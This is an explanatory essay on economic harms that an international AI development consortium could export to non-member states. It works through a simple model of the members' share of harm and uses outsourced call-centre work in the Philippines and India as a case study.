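# AI harms that would fall mainly on states outside an international AI consortium

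## What a consortium would be, and when its harms fall on others

An international AI consortium is a project in which several governments develop the most capable AI models together, usually while banning rival projects. No such consortium exists yet, but researchers have drafted several in recent years, including one detailed enough to specify voting rules. Most of the drafts give control to a small group of rich states. A member is a state that shares in that control, so a state that only receives some of the benefits is a non-member.

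A consortium has strong reasons to guard against harms to its own citizens. Its reasons to guard against harms elsewhere are weaker, though how much weaker varies greatly by harm. An epidemic that starts outside the consortium will probably spread to its members, while layoffs at a foreign call centre may hardly affect them.

Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives AI examples, including software that assesses the risk posed by defendants before trial, where the buyers gain and the defendants bear the errors, and automation, where the people who benefit are often not the people who lose their jobs. Some harms are also so diffuse that no single company is plainly liable, such as AI eroding trust in what people read online. The paper concludes that AI companies will underinvest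 in preventing such harms. Much the same reasoning applies to a group of governments, except that the people left out of the calculation are foreigners. The foreigners' own governments can't simply rely on regulation to protect them, because AI products and AI accidents cross borders so easily that national rules may fail even at home, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023).

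### Who would be in it

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill set out a detailed design for a consortium in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the relevant human experts, though many people use a less demanding definition. He models the consortium on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

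MacAskill names nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, make up the Five Eyes, a group that already shares secret intelligence. He picks the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the world's supply of advanced chips depends on them. Taiwan is at least as important to that supply, but he leaves it off the founding list to make China more likely to join later. He presumes the US would refuse to have China as a founder, so he does not propose it.

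Other states can join later by buying equity in the project, as can companies, though without votes. Members promise not to train any model using more than a set amount of computation (initially 10^27 arithmetic operations) without the project's approval. The US holds 52% of the votes, which lets it settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Non-member states that stop training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) count as "in good standing" and receive certain benefits.

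MacAskill calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give anyone but the US a meaningful say. He is also tentative about the whole idea. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which collects this note and its companions, presents most of them as something like work in progress, on a line of research that the group doesn't currently plan to continue. So the proposal is best read as a worked-out sketch that no government has backed.

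An older plan is stricter and more open. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single high-security facility as the only place where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI, with a global moratorium everywhere else. The US and China might champion the project, any state could sign up, and all signatories would share the benefits. If every state signed, there would be no non-members and little question of exported harm. The paper explicitly sets aside the plan's political feasibility.

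In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) by contrast describes a partnership of the US, its allies and leading Western AI companies. The allies he considers likely to join are the UK, some European states such as the Netherlands or France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. This list overlaps heavily with MacAskill's because both start from who has money, chips and the US government's trust. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult its partners, who could complain or leave. He would not ban private projects outright, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it.

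### The members' share

Suppose a consortium is considering some step, such as releasing a model or withdrawing one. Let *G* be what the members gain from it. Let *H* be the expected harm to the whole world, members included: the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. And let *s* be the fraction of that harm which falls on the members, or the members' share for short. A consortium that cares only about its members will take the step whenever

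*G* > *sH*.

An impartial observer would want it to go ahead only when *G* > *H*. (This ignores any benefit to non-members, which is discussed below.) The cases to worry about are those where *sH* < *G* < *H*, because the members gain on net while the world as a whole loses.

Suppose the members' gain, *G*, is 10 and the total harm to the world, *H*, is 100, in any unit. If the members' share of the harm is 5%, they lose 5 and gain 10, so they go ahead, and everyone else loses 95. If their share is 30%, they would lose 30 to gain 10, so they hold back. The break-even share is *G*/*H*, which is 10% here. Above it, the members' self-interest protects outsiders as well.

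A harm with a low *s* is an exported harm, which members can profit from causing while others bear most of it. A shared harm is one that members cannot avoid and that affects them about as badly as anyone else. Human extinction is the extreme case. Most real harms fall somewhere in between, depending on their return routes, the ways in which harm abroad comes back to affect members. One route, which Belfield mentions, is that misuse of AI in poorer countries might threaten rich ones, much as lapses in laboratory safety there already do. Another is lost trade. In the example above, suppose that 9 of the 100 units of harm fall on members directly, and that the damage abroad then causes them a further 5 units of harm through lost exports. Members now bear 14 of 105 units, so their share has risen from 9% to about 13%, which is enough to change their decision.

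The rule assumes that holding back prevents the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) models a case where it doesn't. Two players race to deploy AGI, and if either one's system fails catastrophically, each of them loses *D*. The total harm is 2*D* and each player counts only its own half, so *s* is 50%, which is high. Even a very large *D* doesn't stop the race in this model, because a player who waits will still lose *D* if the rival deploys and fails. The loss therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting.

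This result holds only if a rival is already racing and the winner takes almost the entire prize. A consortium that had stopped all other frontier projects would have no such rival, and the simple rule would describe its incentives fairly well. If it were still racing against a large outside power, it would be more like Tan's players, and even a high members' share might not restrain it.

### Heads or income

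The value of *s* for the nine founders depends on the unit of counting, and it varies enough between units to reverse the answer in the example.

The nine states hold about 9% of the world's population and produce somewhat over 40% of its output at market exchange rates. They would therefore bear about 9% of a harm that fell equally on everyone on Earth, but over 40% of one that fell in proportion to income, as a worldwide financial crash roughly might. With *G* = 10 and *H* = 100, the founders would go ahead in the per-head case, where the harm to members (9) is less than *G*, and hold back in the income case, where it (43) is much greater.

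The table gives the same calculation for two other groups. Both the population and the output figures are approximate.

| Group | Share of world population | Share of world output | Harm to the group if *H* = 100: equal per head | Harm to the group if *H* = 100: proportional to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 4% | 26% | 4 | 26 |
| Nine founders | 9% | 43% | 9 | 43 |
| Nine founders, China and the rest of the EU | 31% | 72% | 31 | 72 |

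If the nine founders acted selfishly, they would tolerate up to about 11 units of harm for each unit of gain when the harm is spread equally per person. When the harm is spread in proportion to income, they would tolerate slightly more than 2 units.

The output figure depends partly on convention. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for the fact that a dollar buys more in India than in Germany, the founders' share of world output drops to somewhat under 30%. Analysts who put a money value on a life often base it on what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying, and richer people can pay more. A disease that kills at the same rate everywhere is then counted as a harm proportional to income, which raises the members' share of the harm from 9% towards 40% even though the deaths are the same.

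Many harms spread evenly over neither people nor money. If a step wipes out one industry in two non-member countries, the members' share of the harm is close to zero apart from return routes. The figures of 9% and 43% are therefore reference points for harms that do spread evenly over people or money, not limits on the members' share.

The US-only row matters because the US can win any ordinary vote by itself under the Forethought design. If it voted purely in its own interest, the relevant shares for ordinary decisions would be 4% and 26%, compared with the US's own part of the gain. The nine-country figures apply to major decisions, which the other founders can block. Even with China and the rest of the EU included, as in the bottom row, over two thirds of humanity would be outside, and a state that bought a small amount of equity would count as a member without having much influence.

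### What exposure to risk entitles people to

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that the project owes something to outsiders who bear part of its risk. They are discussing the existential risk that might come with building superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to that risk like everyone else, without having been asked. They say fairness therefore requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefit if things turn out well.

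From this they draw a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the *chance* of harm that someone else's activity imposes on them, especially when the victims could not be compensated afterwards because they would be dead or the culprit could not pay.

The argument is explicitly conditional, binding an actor only to the extent that the actor accepts norms of fairness. It also leaves the amount open. If it is sound, it should apply at least as well to exported harms, because the Azerbaijani girl bears the same risk as a girl in Ohio, while someone exposed to an exported harm bears more than an equal share for a project in which she has no say.

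Would compensation make a consortium more careful? Only some forms of it would. Let *w* be the weight that the consortium gives to a unit of harm to outsiders, either because it cares about them or because it has to pay for the damage. The rule then becomes

*G* > *sH* + *w*(1 − *s*)*H*.

This is the selfish test when *w* = 0 and the impartial test when *w* = 1. A payment that rises with the risk imposed increases *w*. A flat annual payment may be fair, but it leaves *w* unchanged and gives the consortium no added reason for caution, because the consortium owes the same amount whether or not it takes the dangerous step.

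The weight *w* needed to make the founders hold back depends on the total harm *H*. With *G* still at 10 and *s* at 9%, if *H* = 100, a weight of a little over 1% is enough, because the founders' own share of the harm is 9, almost as much as their gain. If *H* = 20, the step still does the world twice as much harm as it brings the members in gains, but *w* has to be more than 45% to stop it. Founders who gave only a small weight to harm to foreigners would therefore forgo the most harmful steps but still take some that do more harm than good.

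Bostrom and colleagues also argue that in a very rich future, what matters is that generosity isn't zero. A state so wealthy that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life should give that 0.1%, and whether it then gives 1% or 10% might hardly matter. This seems right about sharing wealth, but it is less reassuring about restraint, because a weight of 0.1% on other people's losses would change almost no decisions.

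Bostrom and colleagues also appeal to self-interest. Nobody yet knows for sure who will build advanced AI, or where, and most people would prefer a secure, modest share of the gains to a small chance of an enormous one. Nearly everyone would therefore benefit from agreeing in advance to share the gains, as a kind of insurance. But founding a consortium removes much of this uncertainty. Once nine states know they are members, they have less reason to want that insurance, so the argument is more likely to persuade them before they sign the treaty.

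### Two cautions

The discussion so far leaves out what non-members gain from AI. They may gain a lot, for example from cheap expertise and new medicines, and what matters in the end is their net position. Bostrom and colleagues note in a footnote that charging an activity for its harms to others without crediting it for its benefits to others can produce worse incentives than doing neither. In the running example, non-members bear 91 of the 100 units of harm. If the same step also brings them benefits worth 95, they are 4 ahead, and the world as a whole is 5 ahead. A consortium that had to pay for the full 91, with no credit for the 95, would refuse a step that leaves both members and non-members better off.

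Even if the total is positive, some countries may lose heavily, because the country that loses its export industry may not be the one that gets the cheap medicine. It is also far from settled that the total is positive. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports analyst Anton Leicht's view that states without a frontier developer of their own absorb AI's disruption and capture few of its gains. Hausenloy and colleagues likewise expect developing states to suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous AI. Both views are arguments from these states' weak position rather than measurements, and the balance could easily differ between countries, which is a reason to examine each harm separately.

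Many of these harms would also happen without a consortium. As Schwab and colleagues point out, developers in the US and China already build most of the leading models, while the risks are worldwide. Most governments are already trying to govern systems made abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax. It would be a mistake to blame a consortium for all of that. For a harm that would happen anyway, the useful question is whether a consortium would take it more seriously than the alternatives would.

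A consortium would probably be a modest improvement on a project run by the US government alone, judged by how much of the world its members represent. MacAskill compares an international project with a US-only project, private companies under regulation, and a global project led by the UN. Moving from the US alone to the nine founders raises the members' share of world population from 4% to 9%, and their share of world output from 26% to 43%. Companies are likely to do worse than either a US-only project or a consortium. Belfield argues that they don't have to take externalities into account as a national or allied project would, and harming foreigners who are not customers and can't sue successfully may cost a company nothing. A UN-led project would bring both shares close to 100% on paper, but Forethought's comparison rates it as less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security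 Council. The improvement over a US-only project also depends on the other founders using their votes, which the design deliberately limits to a few decisions.

The comparison looks worse for harms that a consortium would make possible. As long as several developers compete, a state that one of them turns away can try another. A successful ban on rival projects removes that option. Under the Forethought design, a country that loses its good standing is excluded from all AI-related trade.

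## Outsourced office work in the Philippines and India

Business process outsourcing (BPO) means hiring an outside firm, often abroad, to do office work such as answering customers' calls, keeping accounts or processing forms. Companies in rich countries have sent this work to the Philippines and India for decades because wages there are much lower. AI can do a growing part of it. If an American company replaces a Manila call centre with an AI model, the company saves money and the Philippines loses the jobs, which makes BPO an obvious candidate for an exported harm.

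### What the two countries have at stake

In 2024 the Philippine outsourcing industry employed 1.8 million people, 3.8% of all workers, and earned $38 billion, according to AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. Zapanta's *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift* cites 2025 figures of 1.9 million workers and a little over $40 billion from IBPAP, the industry's trade association. Contact centres, which mostly handle phone calls and chats with customers, provide almost nine in ten of the jobs.

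AMRO puts the Philippine outsourcing industry's 2024 revenue at 8.2% of GDP. The industry's own contribution to GDP is smaller, because it excludes what the firms buy from other businesses. But the industry also supports landlords, shops and bus drivers in the cities where it operates, and it brings in more foreign currency than anything except remittances from Filipinos working abroad.

The figures for India are less solid. Outsource Accelerator's *AI threatens millions of BPO jobs in India and Philippines* attributes 6 million workers and 7% of GDP to the industry, citing a CNA Insider report. These are second-hand figures from a website that matches clients with outsourcing firms. The total must also include software and IT services, where pay is higher and the tasks are different. Even 6 million workers are only about 1% of India's labour force, which is well over 500 million.

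Most of the clients are in states that would probably be members of the consortium. North America buys about 70% of what the Philippine industry sells, and Europe and the Asia-Pacific region buy 15% each, according to industry figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. The paper also contains the most careful estimate so far of how many Philippine jobs AI might replace.

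### How the IMF study reaches 14%

Cucio and Hennig distinguish between exposure, which is whether AI can do many of the tasks in a job, and complementarity, which is whether AI is more likely to help the worker than to replace them. A lawyer and a telemarketer both have high exposure because both work mainly with language. But a lawyer is responsible for the advice and has to deal with courts and clients in person, so AI is more likely to speed up the lawyer's work than to replace the lawyer.

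Both scores come from earlier research. For exposure, Felten and colleagues used survey ratings of how relevant ten things AI does, such as translation, speech recognition and reading comprehension, are to various human abilities. They then weighted those abilities by how much each of 774 occupations depends on them. For complementarity, Pizzinelli and colleagues scored occupations on communication, responsibility, physical conditions, how critical the work is, how routine it is and the skill it requires.

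Cucio and Hennig then called a score "high" if it was above the median occupation's, and matched the results to the Philippine labour force survey of October 2022, which covers about 80,000 people in work and distinguishes 436 occupations. They found the following:

| Group | Examples | Share of Philippine workers |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high complementarity | Managers, teachers, lawyers, civil engineers | 22% |
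| High exposure, low complementarity | Call-centre agents, accountants, secretaries, clerks | 14% |
| Low exposure | Farm workers, builders, cleaners, waiters | 64% |

The 14% in the middle row are the workers classed as at risk of displacement. The method ranks jobs against each other, using the median exposure score as the cut-off, so the figure is neither a forecast that 14% will lose their jobs nor a probability. If AI became twice as good at everything, all the exposure scores and their median would rise, and the 14% would stay the same.

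The estimated at-risk share of 14% for the Philippines also depends on the data used. When Cucio and Hennig repeated the exercise with coarser figures from the International Labour Organization, which distinguish only 43 occupations and so group together jobs that differ a lot, the share was 27%. Another reason 14% might be too low is that the task descriptions come from American jobs, and some research suggests that the same job involves more routine work in a poorer country. Cucio and Hennig describe their estimates as on the conservative side.

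BPO workers make up only about 3% of the Philippine workforce. Nearly three quarters of the workers in the paper's BPO category are contact-centre clerks, who are in the at-risk group, but the industry accounts for at most about 3 of the 14 percentage points. The other 11 or so are mainly people like bookkeepers and secretaries who work for Philippine employers, including the government. If a ministry in Manila replaces its clerks with software, it keeps the savings, minus the AI company's fee, and could spend them on the clerks. The job losses may still be a serious harm, but mostly not one exported from abroad. The 14% therefore overstates the share of jobs that foreign clients could remove, perhaps by a factor of four or five.

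### From a cancelled contract to a lost wage

The best-known evidence that companies cut foreign contracts before their own staff comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first half of 2025, they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences and reviewed over 300 public AI projects. Most of the organisations had gained nothing measurable from AI. Those that did gain often saved the most in back-office work, where some saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing. Others spent 30% less on creative agencies. The report states that the companies made these savings without materially cutting their own workforce.

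Challapally told Axios that the jobs most affected by AI were "already low priority or outsourced" (*AI is already displacing these jobs*, 2025). Axios also reported that one company saved $8 million a year with a tool that cost $8,000, though that is probably not the full cost.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The sample is small, the companies are anonymous, and the report calls its findings preliminary. Project NANDA also develops software standards for AI agents, which the report recommends. The report is a little inconsistent about staff, claiming no material reduction but also mentioning that executives reluctantly put AI-related layoffs at 5–20% of customer support and administrative processing work. Perhaps most importantly, outsourced work isn't necessarily done abroad. Axios wrote of offshore workers, but the report discusses BPO contracts without dividing the savings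 by country, and some of those contracts may well have been with US firms.

Still, there are good reasons to expect foreign contracts to be among the first cuts. A client can let a contract lapse at the end of its term without paying severance or facing angry colleagues. Outsourced tasks are also easier to automate, because the client had to write them down as standard procedures before handing them over.

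Pay differences, however, give employers a reason to replace American workers first. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts a Filipino call-centre worker's pay at roughly $240 to $1,950 a month and an American's at about $2,870. If an AI system can do either job for the same price, the employer saves more by replacing the American. Whether foreign workers lose their jobs first therefore depends on whether the convenience of replacing them outweighs the smaller savings. That balance could change once companies trust the technology enough to reorganise their own departments around it.

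Suppose an American company ends a Philippine contract worth $10 million a year. At the industry's average revenue per worker, about $21,000, the contract employs around 475 people. Running the AI system that replaces them costs $2 million a year, most of which goes to other American companies. The company saves $8 million a year. At the federal tax rate of 21%, about $1.7 million of that goes to the US government and the rest to shareholders, or to customers if competition forces prices down.

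The Philippines loses $10 million of export earnings. Most of the 475 workers lose their wages, at least for a while, and spend less at local businesses. Some claim benefits. The Philippine Social Security System explicitly covers redundancies caused by labour-saving devices, so it may have to pay benefits to workers replaced by an AI system running in Virginia. Many BPO firms operate in special zones with tax incentives, so the government loses less company tax than it would without those incentives, but it also loses tax on the workers' income and spending.

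A small part of the loss would fall on consortium members. Many of the supplier firms have foreign owners. TTEC, for instance, runs call centres in several Philippine cities but is based in Texas, so its shareholders would lose some profit when a client leaves. Filipinos with less income would also buy fewer imports. Both effects are weak, though, and neither is likely to matter to a client deciding whether to renew its contract.

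Under the simple rule, the members' gain *G* is 8 and their share *s* of the harm is close to zero, so self-interested members will always go ahead. Whether the world as a whole loses depends on what the workers do next. If all 475 stay idle for a year, the harm *H* is about 10, more than the gain. If they find work that produces half as much, *H* is only 5, and the world gains 3 overall. Automation differs from a pandemic or a cyberattack because the workers can still take other jobs. An impartial observer who counted only dollars might well approve of ending the contract if the workers found new jobs fairly quickly.

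But dollars are a poor measure here, because a dollar matters more to someone with a low income. Economists commonly assume that a dollar's value to a person is inversely proportional to their income. On that assumption, a dollar is worth between 1.5 and 12 times as much to the Filipino worker as to the American worker in Rogelberg's comparison. The shareholders who collect the savings are probably richer than either worker. Even a weight of 2 on the workers' losses raises the harm in the half-redeployed case from 5 to 10, which again exceeds the gain.

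### Why the winners are unlikely to pay

If the client saves more than the workers lose, it could in principle compensate them in full and still be better off. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) explains why this is much harder between countries than within one. Inside a country, the gains from a new technology often go to people who did nothing to create it, such as the owners of existing capital. A government can tax these windfalls without discouraging much useful activity and give the money to those who lost out. No authority could levy such a tax between countries, and governments care mainly about their own citizens. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that AI could leave entire nations worse off even while it makes the world richer.

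They show how with a short model. Rich countries own capital, *K*, and the developing country has only labour to sell. The world has *L* workers in total, and output is

*Y* = *K*^α *L*^(1−α),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and 1 − α is the share that goes to labour. A labour-saving technology raises α. This has two effects on workers. They get a smaller share of the total, but the total grows. Companies adopt the technology only if capital is abundant enough, which in the model's units means *K*/*L* above 1. Wages nevertheless fall as long as *K*/*L* is below *e*^(1/(1−α)).

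When *K*/*L* = 2, raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 increases world output by about 7% but reduces wages by about 11%. Wages are the developing country's only income, so its income also falls by 11%, while the income of capital owners rises by about a third. When *K*/*L* = 8, the same change raises wages by nearly 3%, because capital is so plentiful that the growth in output outweighs labour's smaller share. So in this model, automation doesn't always hurt countries that export labour, but there is a range of values in which companies will gladly adopt it even though it makes those countries poorer.

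This result may not fit call centres well, because it concerns cheap, mostly unskilled labour, such as textile work, whereas BPO workers are better educated and better paid than most Filipinos. It is also a short-run result. Over time, higher profits lead to more investment, and in the simplest version, with only capital and labour, workers must eventually end up better off. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that this fails if the gains go to the owners of some other scarce resource, such as land. Even if workers do eventually recover, that is not much help to people who are out of work now.

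One proposed remedy is a global tax system that would let countries tax digital transactions within their borders. This could raise money when Filipinos buy AI services from American companies. It would raise nothing when an American client cancels a contract with a Philippine firm, because that leaves no transaction in the Philippines to tax. Poorer countries also find it harder to raise money at home, because much of their economic activity is informal and many people are outside the social insurance system.

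A consortium could in principle supply part of the missing authority, and the Forethought design includes equity payments to some non-members. But to compensate for this harm, the payments would have to go to the countries that lose the most work, and then to the people there who lost it. Payments that depend on something else, such as a promise not to train frontier models, might reach the right governments in amounts that aren't proportional to the damage.

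### The evidence of displacement

In 2022, IBPAP set a target of 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In 2026 it lowered both, and Zapanta reports that it now expects 1.85 to 2.14 million jobs and $43.3 to $50.5 billion in revenue.

| | Jobs (millions) | Revenue ($ billions) | Revenue per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 1.90 | just over 40 | about $21,000 |
| 2026, projected | 1.96 | 42.3 | $21,600 |
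| 2028, original target | 2.50 | 59.0 | $23,600 |
| 2028, revised, low end | 1.85 | 43.3 | $23,400 |
| 2028, revised, high end | 2.14 | 50.5 | $23,600 |

(The last column pairs the low estimates with each other and the high estimates with each other, which seems natural but is an assumption.)

Between the end of 2026 and 2028, the industry would lose about 110,000 jobs at the low end and gain about 180,000 at the high end, leaving it with 360,000 to 650,000 fewer jobs than IBPAP had planned for.

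The final column shows that revenue per job in 2028 is almost exactly what it was in the original plan, because the jobs and revenue targets fell by about the same proportion. If AI were letting Philippine firms do the same work with fewer people, one would expect the jobs target to fall by more. IBPAP is therefore forecasting a smaller industry rather than a more automated one. This is consistent with clients using AI to take work away from the Philippines altogether, the mechanism described above. It is equally consistent with clients taking their work to other countries, and IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, names growing competition from South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Colombia, Costa Rica and Vietnam. He also says that geopolitical uncertainty has made clients slower to invest. These causes can't be separated using the revised targets, which are themselves forecasts from an association whose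 previous forecast was too optimistic.

Employment growth had slowed before the revision. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* gives 8.2% for 2023, 4.4% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.6% for 2026. It also describes "floating status", a legal arrangement that lets an employer suspend workers without pay for up to six months without dismissing them. In late 2025 the Indian firm Wipro put about 400 workers in Cebu on floating status, citing poor performance. TTEC has allegedly put at least 1,500 on floating status. Former employees complained to the labour department that they had lost their jobs because the American phone company Verizon ended its contract with TTEC.

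If the allegations are right, the TTEC case shows how quickly a decision in the US can affect workers in the Philippines. AI may not have been the reason, since Verizon could have ended the contract over price or quality, or moved the work elsewhere. Floating status can also make displacement hard to see in the statistics. A suspended worker still formally has an employer, so headcounts, and perhaps labour force surveys, may still include them.

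Employers may also leave automation out of their reports of job losses. In a June 2026 column in The Manila Times, a worker who had spent over a decade at a large outsourcing firm said it had automated its performance reports, frozen outside hiring and eventually cut half of his department. He said the firm recorded the losses as redundancies, without mentioning automation. This is one anonymous account, but the incentive is plausible, since few companies want to tell the labour department that software replaced their staff. If the practice is common, official records will understate how many jobs AI has eliminated. They could also overstate the number in countries where companies would rather blame layoffs on AI than on falling sales.

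Outsource Accelerator reports that the Indian IT company TCS cut 12,000 jobs, its largest reduction ever, and that Oracle cut another 12,000 in India in April 2026. India's top IT firms added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, compared with thousands the year before.

These numbers sound worse than they are. The 12,000 at TCS are about 2% of its roughly 600,000 employees. The figure of 17 is hires minus departures, and large IT firms lose a sizeable fraction of their staff every year, so a net change of almost zero still means that they hired many replacements. A net figure also doesn't distinguish new graduates from senior engineers, so it can't establish the near-total collapse in entry-level demand that Outsource Accelerator describes. It does show that the biggest firms have stopped growing, which is a real change for an industry that used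 to absorb large numbers of graduates each year. According to the same article, the outsourcing industry as a whole still added 120,000 jobs in India in 2025, and over 80,000 in the Philippines.

Indian IT companies lost about $50 billion of their market value in February 2026, after Anthropic released a coding plugin for its model Claude. Investors seem worried that these companies will lose contracts. The fall is weaker evidence of future job losses, because share prices reflect expected profits, and a firm that automates its own work and keeps its clients could stay profitable while employing far fewer people.

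### The evidence of growth

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reads the data differently. If AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, Slok (2026) argues, it ought to show up first in the Philippines and India. But unemployment is near 5% in the Philippines and near 6% in India, well below the levels of 2021. He also notes that Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to about 2 million. (This seems to be the whole BPO industry. Contact centres alone employ about 1.7 million.)

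The unemployment figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Slok writes that outsourcing accounts for a large share of employment in both countries, but the share is under 4% in the Philippines and about 1% in India. If a tenth of Philippine BPO workers, 190,000 people, lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points in a labour force of about 50 million. In India, the loss of 600,000 jobs would raise it by about 0.1 points. Ordinary fluctuations would hide either change.

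Most people who lost a BPO job would not stay unemployed. Many households in poorer countries can't afford to have an adult earning nothing, so people take whatever work they can find. A former call-centre agent who now drives a motorcycle taxi a few hours a day counts as employed. According to Cucio and Hennig, 10–15% of Filipinos in work want more hours or an additional job.

Philippine unemployment is not clearly falling. It fell from 9% in 2021 to 4.0% by April 2024 as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reported Slok's figure for March 2026 as about 4%, and by July the rate was about 5%. Four months of a noisy series is weak evidence of a trend, but an increase of one percentage point is about 500,000 people, more than a quarter of the BPO workforce. It would be a mistake to blame AI for the increase or to cite the series as proof that AI has done no damage.

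The employment series is better evidence because it measures the industry itself. Employment rose from 1.7 million in 2023 to 1.9 million in 2025, when capable AI models were already widely available. So up to 2025, the jobs that other clients added outnumbered any that AI removed. This growth refutes some earlier predictions. Cucio and Hennig cite a 2017 International Labour Organization study that put 89% of BPO workers at high risk of automation, and the workforce has grown greatly since then.

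The series doesn't measure how many jobs there would have been without AI. It also provides little evidence of what happens once companies use AI widely, because until recently most of them did not. Challapally and colleagues found that only 5% of organisations had brought a specialised AI system into regular use by mid-2025. Madrid himself says that AI has not yet "scaled", and that the employees it has displaced so far have moved to other roles. His association represents employers, which have an interest in reassuring clients and regulators, while the labour unions that report hidden job losses have an interest in tougher protection.

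Slok uses the Jevons paradox to explain why employment would grow even if AI can do so much of the work. The paradox is named after an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, if AI makes each customer call cheaper, companies may offer more of them. A 2023 study led by Erik Brynjolfsson, which Rogelberg describes, found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 support agents by 14% on average. With that gain, a company would need about 12% fewer agents to handle the same number of calls, and it would need more agents than before only if the number of calls rose by over 14%.

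This can happen while AI assists a person, but not if it handles the whole call, because extra calls then create no extra work for people. Whether the paradox keeps protecting Philippine jobs therefore depends on how many calls still need a human. Rogelberg quotes the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky, who expects some companies to keep human agents because customers value them, even if AI can eventually handle the difficult cases. That may be right, but a premium service offered by some companies would probably employ far fewer than 1.7 million people.

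AI may also increase offshoring directly. Brynjolfsson's earlier research on eBay found that automatic translation of listings raised exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that something similar may now be happening with labour, as lower language barriers make it easier to hire people abroad. Nearshore Americas lists over a dozen foreign firms that expanded in the Philippines in the past year, including Concentrix, which plans to create 4,000 jobs in Quezon City, and Omega Healthcare, which is discussing an increase from 2,500 to 5,000 workers. Announcements like these describe plans, and companies publicise openings much more readily than closures. But if AI does make it easier to hire a Filipino instead of an American, some of the harm would fall on workers in member states, and the Philippines would gain.

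AI has probably slowed the growth of outsourced work in both countries, and it has cost some workers their jobs, but the industry has not collapsed in either. The scarcity of new openings is more worrying. *The Manila Times* column puts the number of new Philippine graduates at about 850,000 a year, and contact centres have been one of the main places where young people find a first job. Layoff counts don't include graduates who are never hired. Nobody has published Philippine BPO employment by age, which would be the most direct way to check whether fewer young people are being hired.

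### Young workers in the United States

Such data do exist for the US, and they complicate the idea that the burden falls abroad. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for US employers. It follows a fixed set of firms, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts the workers by age and by how much of their work AI can do.

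Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

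The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. The fall was also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than as an aid. Both findings resemble what the *Manila Times* columnist suspects is happening in the Philippines. The pattern remains when the researchers account for outsourcing, so these jobs have probably not simply moved to Manila or Bengaluru. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the UK, another of the nine founders in MacAskill's proposal.

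Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of the occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Other studies disagree with each other. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one by Johnston and Makridis, which found that American sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs up to 2024, and one by Tucker, which found less hiring of young workers right after ChatGPT's release, though some of that decline may have begun earlier.

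The American evidence is at least as strong as the Philippine evidence, so there is little reason to accept one and dismiss the other. The IMF's coarser occupational figures, the only ones that allow a comparison, also show similar shares of workers at risk, with 27% in the Philippines and 26% in Australia, Japan and Singapore as a group. Two of those three countries are founders in the Forethought design.

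Whether this counts as an exported harm depends on the decision being considered. When a company cancels a Philippine contract, consortium members bear almost none of the harm. The consortium's decision, however, would be whether to release a model that can do office work everywhere, and releasing it would also cause job losses in member states.

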